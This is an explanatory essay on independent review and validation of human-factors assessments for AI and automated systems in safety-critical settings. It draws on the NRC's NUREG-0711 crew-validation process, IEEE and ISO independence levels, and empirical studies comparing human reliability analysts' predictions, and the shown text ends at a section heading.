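# Independent review and validation of human-factors assessments for AI systems in safety-critical operations

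## What a human-factors assessment claims, and what makes a check of it independent

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and the practice of designing machines to suit them. A human-factors assessment tests whether a particular product's intended users can operate, supervise or correct it safely in its intended setting. Makers of reactor control rooms, infusion pumps, cockpits and driver-assistance systems carry out these assessments, usually before the product goes into service and at their own expense. A regulator or customer then has to decide how much to rely on the result, and may ask for an independent check.

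*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on industries where failure can cost lives, found that the most common role for an AI system was helping a person to decide. Suppose, for example, that a chemical plant installs software that reads several hundred sensors. When the software detects a pattern that preceded pump failures in past data, it displays an alert on the control-room screen that coolant pump 3 will probably fail within the hour, with advice to switch to the standby pump. The operator must accept or reject the advice. Accepting a false alert disturbs a healthy process, and rejecting a true one may let a vessel overheat.

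Specialists would call this decision a critical task, meaning a user task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. They would call either mistake a use error, meaning a user action or failure to act that leads to a result neither the maker nor the user intended. The term applies whether the fault lies with the operator or with the screen.

### Verification, validation and tests with users

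Verification is checking that a design meets its written specification. If the specification calls for an alert to appear within two seconds, in red, with a confidence figure and two buttons, engineers can verify all of that without an operator. Validation is checking that real users with the real system achieve the intended result under realistic conditions. To validate the alert, engineers need operators to use it while other alarms are sounding and someone is on the telephone. The current revision of IEEE standard 1012 on verification and validation (IEEE, 2025) makes the same distinction, with validation concerning intended use and user needs.

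A system can pass verification when its specification omits an important requirement. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was inattentive. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, traces the death to two design decisions. The designers chose not to warn the driver when the vision software had trouble identifying a threat, and they did not equip the car to detect a distracted driver. They had not recognised either function as an important requirement, so a check against their specification would not have revealed the omissions.

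User tests come at two stages. Formative tests guide the design while it can still change. For example, if two of three operators trying a mock-up overlook the confidence figure, the designers can move it. A summative test is the final user test of the finished design, so if the developer keeps adjusting the screen during the test, it is still formative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, follows the same sequence. The consultancy Research Collective summarises the agency's revised 2026 guidance as a duty to improve the user interface throughout development and then validate the final design.

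With AI there are more layers to test, and the operator is involved only in the later ones. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), separates tests of the model alone, of the model inside a larger system, of people deciding with its help, and of the whole on realistic missions. For the pump alert, these would test the model's accuracy on archived sensor data, delivery of the alert to the screen, the operator's decision, and performance over a run of ordinary shifts at the plant. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that, in practice, testers have concentrated on the technical artefact's performance and reliability and neglected its integration with operators.

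### Four claims in one sentence

If the supplier announces that its alert has "completed human-factors validation", a plant manager could take this to mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the supplier carried out the assessment, that operators passed the test, that someone else obtained the same result, or that the alert is safe in operation.

A dated protocol, a list of participants, session recordings and a note of every departure from the plan can show that an assessment was completed. These records can all be in order even when the outcome is bad, for example when four of fifteen operators reject a genuine alert and the team documents this faithfully. They can also be in order when the team never set a pass mark, in which case no outcome could have counted as bad. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site for professional articles, makes a related distinction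 about company promises that a person will review AI outputs. It separates the promise from the mechanism that gives the reviewer enough time, information and authority to disagree, and from the record that the mechanism operated. A log entry may prove that the operator clicked "accept", but it doesn't show whether she looked at the pump's vibration readings first.

To claim a pass, the supplier needs criteria written before the first session, results for each critical task, and an explanation of every use error. It also needs to test with representative users from each distinct user population, which the FDA expects, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. At the plant, that would mean newly qualified operators as well as the veterans who helped design the screen.

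A second test may not reproduce a perfect result. If 18 in every 100 operators would fail the task, a group of fifteen would still all pass about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score from fifteen people therefore cannot exclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of almost one in five. A second team might see three failures without either team having made a mistake. A moderator's hint, a lenient scorer or people's tendency to behave differently under observation can also distort the results. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend described students who performed unnaturally on an AI-based surgical training system because they feared it would record their mistakes.

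Checking for agreement between teams requires a second team with its own participants and scoring, judging by criteria fixed in advance. This is a much stronger check than a single assessment, but the teams may share an assumption. If both tested operators in a quiet room with one alert at a time, neither learned how operators perform at three in the morning with forty alarms on the screen. Missy Cummings, the engineer who wrote the 2023 paper on AI and systems engineering, described a similar gap at the National Academies workshop, where she said that people were able to oversee autonomous vehicles but not to intervene in time to prevent a crash. She also warned against assuming that a system developed for one context will work in another, citing the robotaxi company Cruise, which expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses.

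Showing that a system is safe in operation requires data on how people and the system perform together after deployment. For the alert, this means incident reports, logs that match each accepted or rejected alert with what the pump then did, and ideally a comparison with similar plants that lack the software. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence on its own. Cristina Banks, another speaker at the workshop, noted that rewarding workers for being accident-free can give them a reason not to report accidents. Serious failures may also be too rare to show up in a year or two.

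A system can be safe even if nobody has established all four claims about it. For example, an alert that nobody assessed may do no harm, perhaps because operators ignore it.

### Independence in method, management and money

The usual terms for independence come from software engineering. An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial types. The annex is informative, so a firm can follow the standard without adopting these categories, but they apply well to tests with people.

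Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own tools. In a human-factors test, the tools are the scenarios, the scoring rules and the simulator. IEEE allows reviewers to share a simulator when a separate one would cost too much, provided they test it first, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the product. If the plant's simulator delivers alerts a few seconds sooner than the real network does, every team that uses it will get better results than it should.

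Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review. It chooses what to test, how and when, and it sends its findings to the programme's managers and the developers at the same time, without asking the developers for approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. Otherwise, when a project runs late, the developers can divert the review money to fixing the project's own problems.

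A reviewer can be independent of a programme's management but still depend on the programme for funding. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written by a committee that examined NASA's Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme's management. But the programme paid for part of the office's checking.

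IEEE grades five common arrangements on each kind of independence:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, outside the developer's management | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate firm that reports to the lead contractor, which also manages development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
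| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff who work alongside the developers and report to the same level of management | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form for software whose failure could kill people. IEEE's grades for independence are debatable, though. It rates the modified form's financial independence as rigorous because the reviewers have their own budget. The National Academies committee observed that, in a similar arrangement, reviewers and developers receive both direction and funding from one organisation inside the lead contractor. The committee's reading seems safer, since a separate budget gives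 little protection if a manager whose project is late can cut it.

Independent review can also be slower. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further reviewers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. Internal reviewers know the product and can raise a problem the same day, but they also share the developers' assumptions and may be reluctant to criticize colleagues they see regularly.

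ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, grades independence differently for carmakers. It sets four levels of independence for the person who reviews, audits or assesses a manufacturer's safety work. The check is recommended at I0 and required at I1, and at both levels someone other than the work's author must do it. I2 requires someone from outside the author's team who reports to a different direct superior. I3 requires someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. An employee of the same carmaker can meet I3, so even the top level may amount to only "internal" review in IEEE's terms.

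Both scales need some care when applied to human factors. The ISO standard covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics, not their nominal performance, so it doesn't cover an operator misreading a pump alert that works as designed. The 2004 edition of the IEEE standard lists usability analysis as an optional task. The levels describe how independent a reviewer is from the developer, and a certificate under either standard is weak evidence about users. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) extends the demand for independence to AI auditors, including internal ones, who must have no conflict of interest with the company or department they examine. Who should pay and accredit these auditors is a separate dispute.

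### Repeating, reanalysing, reading

An outside reviewer who spends two days on the summary report may learn less than one of the supplier's own engineers who repeats the assessment sessions. Both can call their work an independent review, so it matters what the reviewer did as well as whom they answer to.

Suppose the supplier reports fourteen successes from fourteen operators and notes that it excluded a fifteenth for inadequate training. A reviewer with only the report can question the exclusion, ask why the test left out a critical task, or object that the conclusion goes beyond the numbers. Now suppose the supplier also releases the recordings, and a reviewer reanalyses the data. She finds that the fifteenth operator had the same training as the others and failed, and that the moderator gave a hint in two of the reported successes, which reduces the result to twelve out of fifteen. She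 could not have found this from the report alone.

Someone has to repeat the test with new people to find out how other operators would have done, or what would have happened in situations the supplier never staged. Repeating the supplier's script shows whether the result is stable, but misses whatever the script left out. Reviewers who write their own scenarios cover more ground, but if their result differs, they cannot immediately tell whether the operators or the scenarios caused the difference. A new test that uses people, sites or data that the developer did not use is an external validation. Repetition is expensive, especially where the test needs complete crews in a full control-room simulator, as in nuclear power.

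The National Academies committee made a similar distinction for software. Some reviewers follow the development process by attending design reviews, monitoring tests and checking that the team keeps to its standards. Others analyse the product and test it themselves. The committee warned that reviewing the process alone does not guarantee a good product. It also accepted that an exhaustive review of the product costs too much, so most programmes mix the two.

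Independence also depends on who sets the scope of the review. Intermetrics, a contractor and one of the Shuttle's outside reviewers, concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It examined other parts only occasionally, after the programme had identified them as urgent. To that extent the programme was choosing what its reviewers looked at, which managerial independence is supposed to prevent.

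### Why AI makes the human part harder to test

A conventional alarm with a fixed threshold gives every operator in a test the same stimulus, but an AI system may not. Bach and colleagues note that AI systems may change as they learn and produce a different output each time. A model that its developers have frozen will usually return the same answer to exactly the same input. However, live sensor readings never repeat exactly, and Cummings points out that neural networks can struggle with data only slightly different from their training data. Two operators in nominally the same scenario may therefore face different alerts, so the scorers are comparing performance on different tasks. The supplier can make the test repeatable by replaying recorded alerts to everyone, but this removes the variation that operators will have to handle at work.

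Some of that variation consists of failures that nobody predicted, and the operator is there largely to catch them. Test designers can stage only the failures they know about. Cummings calls the rest blind spots, and wrote in 2023 that neither industry nor government had agreed on acceptable practice for testing such systems. Official guidance has since begun to cover human factors. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US Defense Department guidebook on testing during development, lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the areas to test. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability.

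Developers may also retrain the model or alter its threshold after the summative test, and Cummings warns that seemingly small software changes can have unexpected effects. She calls for routine testing after deployment, with people in the loop, whenever the software or the environment changes meaningfully, though she acknowledges that researchers have yet to define a "meaningful" change. A plant can also change while the model stays the same. If new pumps vibrate differently from the old ones, for example, the old data no longer describe the plant's equipment accurately.

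Users' responses to alerts also change with experience. Suppose the software checks the pump 2,000 times and a real fault is developing in ten of those checks. It catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the healthy checks, or about 100 times, so roughly one alert in twelve is genuine. In a two-hour test where half the alerts are genuine, an operator has good reason to take each one seriously, but after some months at the plant she has learnt to reject them.

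Now the supplier improves the model and cuts the false alarms to two. Nine in eleven alerts are true, so the operator's best habit is to accept them. The danger is now automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking. At the National Academies workshop, Hatim Rahman, who studies organisations, listed overreliance on AI outputs among people's responses to routine use. The physician David Bates expressed concern that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. An update that improves the model can therefore invalidate a user test that the earlier version passed, and a short session with new users will probably miss the overreliance.

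Bach and colleagues found that studies of people working with AI in safety-critical industries relied most on subjective measures, such as users' perceptions, attitudes and reported trust. But an operator can like and trust a pump's alerts and still accept a false one. The measures that matter for safety are how many true alerts operators reject and how many false ones they accept. Someone has to count these errors again after months of use and after each substantial change to the model.

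## Nuclear control rooms: testing crew and system together

In nuclear power, the summative test is a simulator exercise with complete crews, called integrated system validation. It is meant to show whether the equipment, software, procedures and people together meet performance requirements and support safe operation. In the United States, the company applying for a licence or design approval runs the test, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then reviews it against its own *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). Much of the reasoning behind the criteria comes from *Integrated System Validation*, a 1997 report by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the NRC. Both documents deal with conventional automation rather than AI.

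*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), describes NUREG-0711 as the NRC's human-factors process guide. Revision 3, published in November 2012, still appears to be current. NRC staff use the guide to judge applications, but the binding requirements are in statutes, regulations, licences and orders.

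Engineers used to consider a complex system validated once they had shown its components were reliable. O'Hara and colleagues reject this approach because many failures arise from how parts and people interact. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling system. Water escaped through the valve, the pressure fell, and water elsewhere in the system flashed to steam, forcing more water into the pressurizer. The pressurizer's level gauge read high, and an operator later testified that he took this to mean the system held too much water. In fact, the core had too little. He was interpreting the gauge using an emergency procedure written for the accidents designers had anticipated. A test of the gauge alone would have found nothing wrong, since the pressurizer really was full.

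### How the test works

The applicant first verifies the design without a crew test, checking that operators have every display and control their tasks require and that these follow human-factors guidelines. It corrects any significant faults before moving on to the simulator.

A control room may have thousands of displays and controls, so the NRC accepts a sample of operating conditions. The sample should include ordinary start-up and shutdown, failed instruments, blank screens, and major accidents, some of them beyond what the plant was designed to withstand. It should also cover every human action that the applicant's analyses identify as important to safety, as well as tasks that have no detailed procedure. Some scenarios should strain the crew, for example with a burst of alarms after a quiet period, and some should provoke errors to see whether the crew recovers. The NRC warns applicants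 against favouring textbook accidents, scenarios that are easy to run, or ones in which they expect only good outcomes.

The crews should be licensed operators rather than engineers or instructors, with the same mix of experience and age as the people who will run the plant. Applicants should exclude members of the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews selected for their skill. Applicants should train participants much as plant staff are trained, until performance stops improving between trials, but without rehearsing the test scenarios.

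For each scenario, the test team writes down the plant's starting state, the failures that will occur, what triggers them and when the scenario ends. Operators will want to telephone people outside the control room, so the team also scripts the likely answers. The simulator should match the real control room closely, including its background noise and the delay before a reading reaches the screen. It should also include the controls that the scenario doesn't need, because they can affect how people use the neighbouring controls it does need.

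The applicant labels each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures, such as whether the crew restored cooling before the water fell below a set level, determine whether the design is valid. Diagnostic measures help explain the result. They include how long operators spent searching through screens, how well they understood the plant's condition and how heavy their workload was. Every measure needs a criterion with a stated basis, which may be an engineering requirement, the performance of earlier systems or expert judgement. Reviewers should probably look hardest at criteria based on expert judgement, since these are the easiest to set at a level the design will meet.

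A pilot study comes first, using participants who won't take part in the main trials. In the main trials, each crew works through a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment evens out differences between crews only when there are many crews.

When performance misses a criterion, the applicant records a "human engineering discrepancy". It has to resolve any discrepancy on a pass/fail measure before the design can be accepted. It should also correct lesser discrepancies that might affect safety, unless it can justify leaving them, and consider whether several small ones add up to a serious problem. The applicant then evaluates each correction, generally with the method that revealed the discrepancy. For a failure in the simulator, this means more trials. If the rule against using earlier participants also applies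 to these trials, the applicant must find new crews.

### Four kinds of validity

O'Hara and colleagues treat validation as an inference from the simulator to the plant. A wrong inference can mean accepting a design that will perform unacceptably or rejecting one that would have performed well. They identify four kinds of validity that the inference requires.

System representation validity is the degree to which the test includes the features of the real plant that matter, such as its operators and the events they may face. A test that uses instructors in place of licensed operators lacks this validity. A test can also lose it later, for example if the plant changes its qualification requirements for operators, because the crews originally tested may no longer resemble the people on shift.

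Performance representation validity depends on choosing measures that reflect safety. If the test team records only whether the reactor stayed within its limits, a poor design can pass because a skilled crew compensates by working extremely hard. The crew could not keep up that effort through a long emergency. Measuring performance can also change it. If a tester asks about steam pressure, an operator may check a gauge she had been ignoring.

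Test design validity concerns how the team conducts the trials. For example, if the most experienced crews get all the difficult scenarios, every crew may pass even though the less experienced crews could not have handled those scenarios. A careless briefing can also distort the results, because operators who hear beforehand that the procedures may be misleading will behave differently from operators who follow them in good faith.

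Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the observed results support conclusions about performance in general. A team loses it by assuming that the design is acceptable until the data show otherwise. A small, noisy test then favours the applicant, because it will rarely produce clear evidence of a fault. O'Hara and colleagues place the burden of proof on the applicant, so the team assumes that performance is unacceptable until the results lie well inside the limits.

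Even with all four, a good result does not prove that the design will always work. O'Hara and colleagues compare a design to a scientific theory, which can survive attempts to refute it but can never be proven, so they say that a successful programme "has failed to invalidate the design".

### Who runs the test and who reviews it

The NRC requires the validation team to be independent of the design team, but not of the designers' organisation. Members of the validation team should never have worked on the design. A different person or group should check the data analysis, and they may also come from the same organisation. The criteria set no conditions on who manages the validation team or controls its budget, so the arrangement may be no stronger than the internal form on the IEEE scale.

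O'Hara and colleagues justify the separation mostly by the risk of bias during the trials. Testers who designed the system may give crews subtle cues or score them generously, and operators may be reluctant to criticise a design in front of its designers. Keeping designers out of the test team prevents much of this bias, but it does less to reduce pressure from managers who need the plant approved.

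Applicants can send the NRC their test plan before the trials or submit only the completed results. The plan must contain the actual scenarios, measures and acceptance criteria, not a promise to develop them later. After the NRC reviews the plan, the applicant runs the trials, reports the results and explains any departure from the plan. Submitting the plan first is the stronger option because an outside body then examines the acceptance criteria before anyone knows the results.

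The guide also allows NRC staff to verify a sample of the work and watch the trials, but doesn't require either. The applicant still supplies the crews, the simulator and the scoring, and the criteria don't require the NRC to repeat the test with its own crews. The review therefore cannot show whether a second team would have reached the same conclusion. Researchers have approached that question by comparing analysts' predictions with crew performance.

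### A worked example with three crews

NUREG-0711 describes a fault that crews may have to diagnose with little help from their procedures. In a pressurized water reactor, radioactive water from the core flows through tubes in a steam generator and heats clean water on the other side. If a tube ruptures, the main sign is radiation on the clean side. If the radiation monitors there have also failed, operators have only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, and they have to work out what happened from their understanding of the plant.

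Suppose an applicant tests this scenario with three crews, and its engineering analysis gives them 30 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. Each crew also faces a turbine trip and a loss of off-site power. The applicant rotates the order so that each scenario comes first, second and third once, an arrangement known as a Latin square. The invented results are as follows:

| Crew | Order of scenarios | Time to isolate | Diagnostic findings |
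|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rupture, power loss, turbine trip | 19 minutes | Suspected a rupture early |
| B | Turbine trip, rupture, power loss | 22 minutes | Moderate workload |
| C | Power loss, turbine trip, rupture | 28 minutes | Blamed a faulty gauge for 11 minutes; very high workload |

All three crews pass, with an average time of 23 minutes. However, the NRC tells applicants to allow a margin of error, because actual performance may vary more than performance in the test. If crews' times are normally distributed, these results imply about a one-in-six chance that the next crew will take more than 30 minutes. (The standard deviation is 4.6 minutes, so the limit is 7 ÷ (4.6 × √(4/3)) ≈ 1.3 standard errors of prediction above the mean, with two degrees of freedom.) This estimate is rough, because three results are too few to show whether the distribution is normal, but the chance is far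 too high for an applicant to ignore.

Crew C passed, but its diagnostic findings should worry the applicant. The display may make a rupture look like a faulty gauge, in which case the display needs changing. The operators may instead have been tired, since they faced the rupture last, after two other emergencies, or they may have been a weaker crew. Rotating the order of the emergencies stops it from affecting every crew in the same way. But only one crew faced the rupture in each position, so the applicant cannot separate the effect of the order from the difference between crews.

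The pass shows that three representative crews could handle this rupture, with these failed monitors, in this simulator. It provides little evidence of how crews would handle a rupture in which different instruments fail. It also provides little evidence of how they would behave in a real emergency, because operators in a simulator know that an event is probably coming and that a wrong decision will have no real consequences.

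During a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an operator did not start a cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and shut the plant for a lengthy clean-up. O'Hara and colleagues cite this as an example of operators' conflicting responsibilities for safety and power production. A simulator exercise doesn't reproduce that conflict, so a crew might start the same cooling method there without hesitation. Partly for such reasons, O'Hara and colleagues base the final safety judgement on several kinds of evidence, including design analyses, tests of the actual plant and a period of successful operation.

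### Objections and alternatives

By the time complete crews can test a finished control room, the applicant has paid for most of the design, and a serious fault is expensive to correct. In a report on modernising control rooms, Idaho National Laboratory describes how to carry out verification and validation throughout the design process as well as at the end. The NRC agrees that designers should test throughout the process, but it treats the earlier tests as part of interface design and reserves the term "validation" for checking that the final design meets its requirements.

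*Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation* calls the validation process tedious and demanding in staff and time, with criteria so general that they often confuse analysts in real cases. It proposes using software to manage the repetitive steps, which could reduce the paperwork but not the hours crews spend in a simulator. The NRC limits the burden by accepting tests of a sample of conditions and by not always requiring validation for minor modifications.

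The complaint about generality is partly justified. NUREG-0711 is detailed about scenarios and simulators, but it doesn't specify a minimum number of crews or how large the margin of error should be. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) describes a ranking in which five experts placed integrated system validation first among 11 topics, based on each topic's importance to regulatory review and how soon reviewers needed guidance. However, the ranking dates from about 2010, before the NRC issued Revision 3 of NUREG-0711.

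O'Hara and colleagues accept that testing only a few crews makes it hard to study how much people vary, and that testing more takes more time and money. As a partial remedy, they suggest selecting varied crews and checking that several measures of performance agree. This yields more information from each crew, but it doesn't test types of operators who were never in the simulator.

Rare events are harder to test. O'Hara and colleagues write that the greatest threat to nuclear safety comes from events that designers did not anticipate and operators do not recognise, and a test team cannot stage these. The best available option is to include situations that no procedure adequately covers, such as the tube rupture with failed monitors. Crews that reason well in these situations should have some advantage in an unforeseen event, but the test cannot measure how often they would fail in one.

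John O'Hara, the lead author of both the 1997 report and NUREG-0711, and Stephen Fleger of the NRC have since examined an alternative called multi-stage validation, in which the applicant validates parts of the design from an early stage and combines the results into an overall conclusion. O'Hara and Fleger (2019) reviewed standards, case studies and technical literature on the method and found many benefits and challenges compared with integrated validation alone. They called for further development of the method to give designers and regulators guidance.

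Combining the results is likely to be difficult, because the design may change between an early test and the plant's completion. The validation team may also become less independent. If it reports faults at every stage and the designers act on its reports, it helps shape the design that it must finally judge.

The Guideline for Operational Nuclear Usability and Knowledge Elicitation (GONUKE) combines four phases of development with three types of evaluation: expert review against a standard, studies of users' performance, and interviews or similar methods for learning what operators know. Integrated system validation is one of the twelve resulting combinations. Others include usability tests during design and operators' feedback on their own performance. Developers can take a graded approach, matching the effort to the risk and skipping evaluations that a project doesn't need.

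Boring and colleagues say NUREG-0711 equates evaluation almost exclusively with integrated system validation. This seems too harsh, since the NRC also expects two kinds of design verification, as well as tests during interface design and monitoring of human performance once the plant is running. GONUKE is useful for choosing among evaluations, and an applicant that uses it well should find fewer unexpected problems in the simulator. But it doesn't set the standard that a finished control room must meet, so a regulator would still need a final test or some other basis for its decision.

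### Applying the method to AI

Boring and colleagues (2026) adapt GONUKE to large language models. Their framework, GAINE, covers four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it in use. In each phase, developers verify the model, validate it and benchmark it against other models or earlier versions, using both automated and human methods. Validation at deployment checks whether the system works for users on actual tasks, and validation during monitoring checks whether it still does.

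The examples in the paper involve managing records rather than controlling reactors. One project is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors. Another uses a small language model called MIRACLE to find and summarise documents in the NRC's public archive, and its evaluators combined automated checks with work on user trust. Boring and colleagues leave GAINE's specific tests and measures to later guidance. GAINE is mainly about using people to check a model, and less about whether the model is usable. An AI adviser for a control room could therefore do well on GAINE's checks and still need trials with crews.

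In 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint considerations for developing AI systems. The document covers human and organisational factors, among other subjects, but it sets out general principles and lacks the detailed test criteria of NUREG-0711.

Applying the existing criteria would reveal some of the problems AI might cause. The NRC already expects applicants to test situations where people monitor an automatic system that is important to safety, and to check that operators have enough work to stay vigilant without being overburdened. An applicant whose control room includes an AI adviser could meet this expectation by having the adviser give plausible but wrong advice, then counting how many crews act on it.

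Even so, the trial would probably underestimate automation bias, since operators who expect an event will check advice more carefully than they would after a year at the plant. Experience can also make them too sceptical. O'Hara and colleagues note that indicators fail more often than the process they measure, so operators often at first disbelieve a genuine alarm, despite being trained to trust their instruments.

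An applicant could try to recreate long experience by running many uneventful simulator shifts with good advice before introducing an error, but this would cost considerably more. The alternative is to look for reduced checking after deployment, as part of the performance monitoring that is the last element of NUREG-0711.

Deciding whether a model update needs a new validation is also hard. The NRC calls for review of a new validation when a modification changes operators' tasks or the demands on them, or could degrade their performance. An applicant may be able to skip the validation if the change is expected to have little or no effect on workload and the likelihood of error. Boring and colleagues similarly suggest that a slight refinement to an established language model may need only a limited set of evaluations. But even a small update can change how often operators err, so an applicant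 may not know whether the update qualifies for the exemption until crews have tried the new version.

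## Whether independent assessors reach the same result

A regulator that doubts an applicant's human-factors assessment can ask a second team to assess the same system. If the two teams disagree, one may have made a mistake, or the method may produce different results even when equally competent people use it. To tell which, the regulator needs to know how much competent teams normally differ. Researchers have measured this for human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that operators will fail at a task, and for usability evaluation, which looks for faults in a user interface. The experiments below involved conventional control rooms, software and websites, not AI.

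### Predicting how often crews fail

Human reliability analysis supplies the human part of a nuclear plant's risk assessment, alongside estimates of how often equipment breaks down. Analysts can choose from many methods. In some, they adjust a standard error rate for "performance-shaping factors", such as training, time pressure and display quality. In others, they write out the ways a crew could go wrong and judge how likely each one is.

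The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predictions with the performance of real crews, because two methods can agree with each other and both be wrong. Earlier comparisons had mostly set one method's predictions against another's, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. Fourteen licensed crews in a full-scope simulator at Halden, Norway, faced a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater (the water that the steam generators boil), each in a standard and a more complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts, one of which applied two methods, predicted how likely a crew was to fail at each defined action.

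The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand. The Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the group comparing the two reviewed the predictions before it learned how the crews had done.

Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest predictions for each action, the rest spanned a factor of about 100 on average for the tube ruptures and slightly more than 10 for the loss of feedwater. At a factor of 100, one team might expect a crew to fail once in 1,000 attempts and another once in ten. No method consistently gave higher failure probabilities than the others, which is a problem for regulators who use a simple method for screening on the assumption that it overestimates the chance of failure.

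Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, ran a smaller experiment with four crews at an American plant. Nine teams applied four methods, with at least two teams per method. Unlike the Halden analysts, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers. For most actions, the highest prediction was roughly 10 to 30 times the lowest. For the easiest action it was about 1,000 times the lowest, although every team recognised that this action was the easiest. The teams' predictions were generally closer together than at Halden. The plant visits may explain this, but so may the fact that some analysts had taken part in both studies and most knew the Halden results.

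In both experiments, the analysts tended to be too optimistic about the hardest actions:

| Simulator | What the crew had to do | Crews that failed | Predicted failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | Isolate a ruptured steam generator when the radiation indications have failed | 7 of 14 | Many too low |
| Halden | Deal with a leaking relief valve | All | Many too low |
| Halden | Start emergency cooling before the steam generators dry out, with misleading level gauges | 7 of 10 | Many too low, though most were above 10% |
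| Halden | Having missed that deadline, start the cooling before the core is damaged | 0 of 7 | Many too high |
| US | Stop the main coolant pumps and start another pump after losing cooling and seal water | 4 of 4 | Too low with every method but one |
| US | Isolate a ruptured steam generator after a loss of feedwater, within 40 minutes | 3 of 4 | Several too low |
| US | Isolate a ruptured steam generator with no complications | 0 of 3 | About a thousandfold spread |

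The tube rupture with failed radiation indications is the same kind of fault as in the previous section's worked example, where all three invented crews passed. At Halden, half the real crews failed. If half of all crews would fail, a validation test with three crews would still have a one-in-eight chance of all three passing.

The largest prediction error concerned the relief valve. Every crew failed, but one assessment team had put the probability of failure at 2.5 per cent because it assumed that any crew working through the emergency procedures had already diagnosed the problem correctly.

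Analysts were too pessimistic about the seven crews that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling, all of which recovered in time. Analysts commonly assume that one failure makes the next more likely. The NRC report recommends that they also consider how new information and changing plant conditions can help a crew that has already failed once.

These comparisons are informative only for difficult actions. When none of 14 crews fails, the researchers calculate that the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 10,000 and 13 in 100 (a 90 per cent interval). Two teams' predictions could differ by a factor of 1,000 and both fit that result. The researchers therefore also ranked the actions by difficulty, using recordings and interviews as well as failure counts, and gave this ranking more weight than the match between predicted and observed rates. The American failure counts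 are even weaker evidence because they come from only four crews.

### Different answers from the same method

Some of the spread at Halden came from using different methods, but two teams used the same one, SPAR-H. The NRC uses this method in several regulatory applications. It starts from a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action and 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem. The analyst decides which of these a task involves, then multiplies the probability by a number for each performance-shaping factor.

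A team of NRC and contractor staff treated most tasks as action only, because the crews would be following written procedures. That choice alone made the starting error probability a tenth of the one for diagnosis. The team also counted misleading gauges as part of the scenario's complexity, whereas a team from Idaho National Laboratory counted them as a display fault, for which SPAR-H allows a much larger adjustment. Of the two teams, only the NRC team made predictions that were too low for the hardest actions.

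The NRC team justified its choices by citing the method's documentation. A reviewer who checked only whether the team followed the instructions would probably have approved the analysis.

The American study was designed to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analysts. With a few exceptions, teams using the same method produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other. However, Forester and colleagues found that teams often reached similar numbers through different reasoning. For one demanding task, a team attributed most of the risk to carrying out the action, although the researchers would have expected diagnosis to dominate. Teams that agree on the risk can therefore recommend different changes. The plant may need better displays or training if crews are likely to misread the situation, but different controls if they are likely to operate the wrong one.

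Some of the disagreements had mundane causes. One team misunderstood the definition of a task. Teams formed different impressions from their interviews with trainers. Some analysts gave crews credit for noticing and correcting their own mistakes, while others gave none in order to be cautious. A later review, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, attributes such differences to a lack of clear guidance, which left the depth of the analysis to depend largely on the analysts' knowledge and experience.

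The NRC report argues that the methods' limitations reflect a lack of robustness rather than poor validity overall. This has some support, since the predictions taken together put the four hardest tube-rupture actions in the right order, even though many individual analyses did not. The argument is more convincing when the methods are used to decide which tasks deserve attention than when they are used to decide whether a plant meets a numerical limit, because a tenfold error could easily change the second decision.

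### Different lists of usability problems

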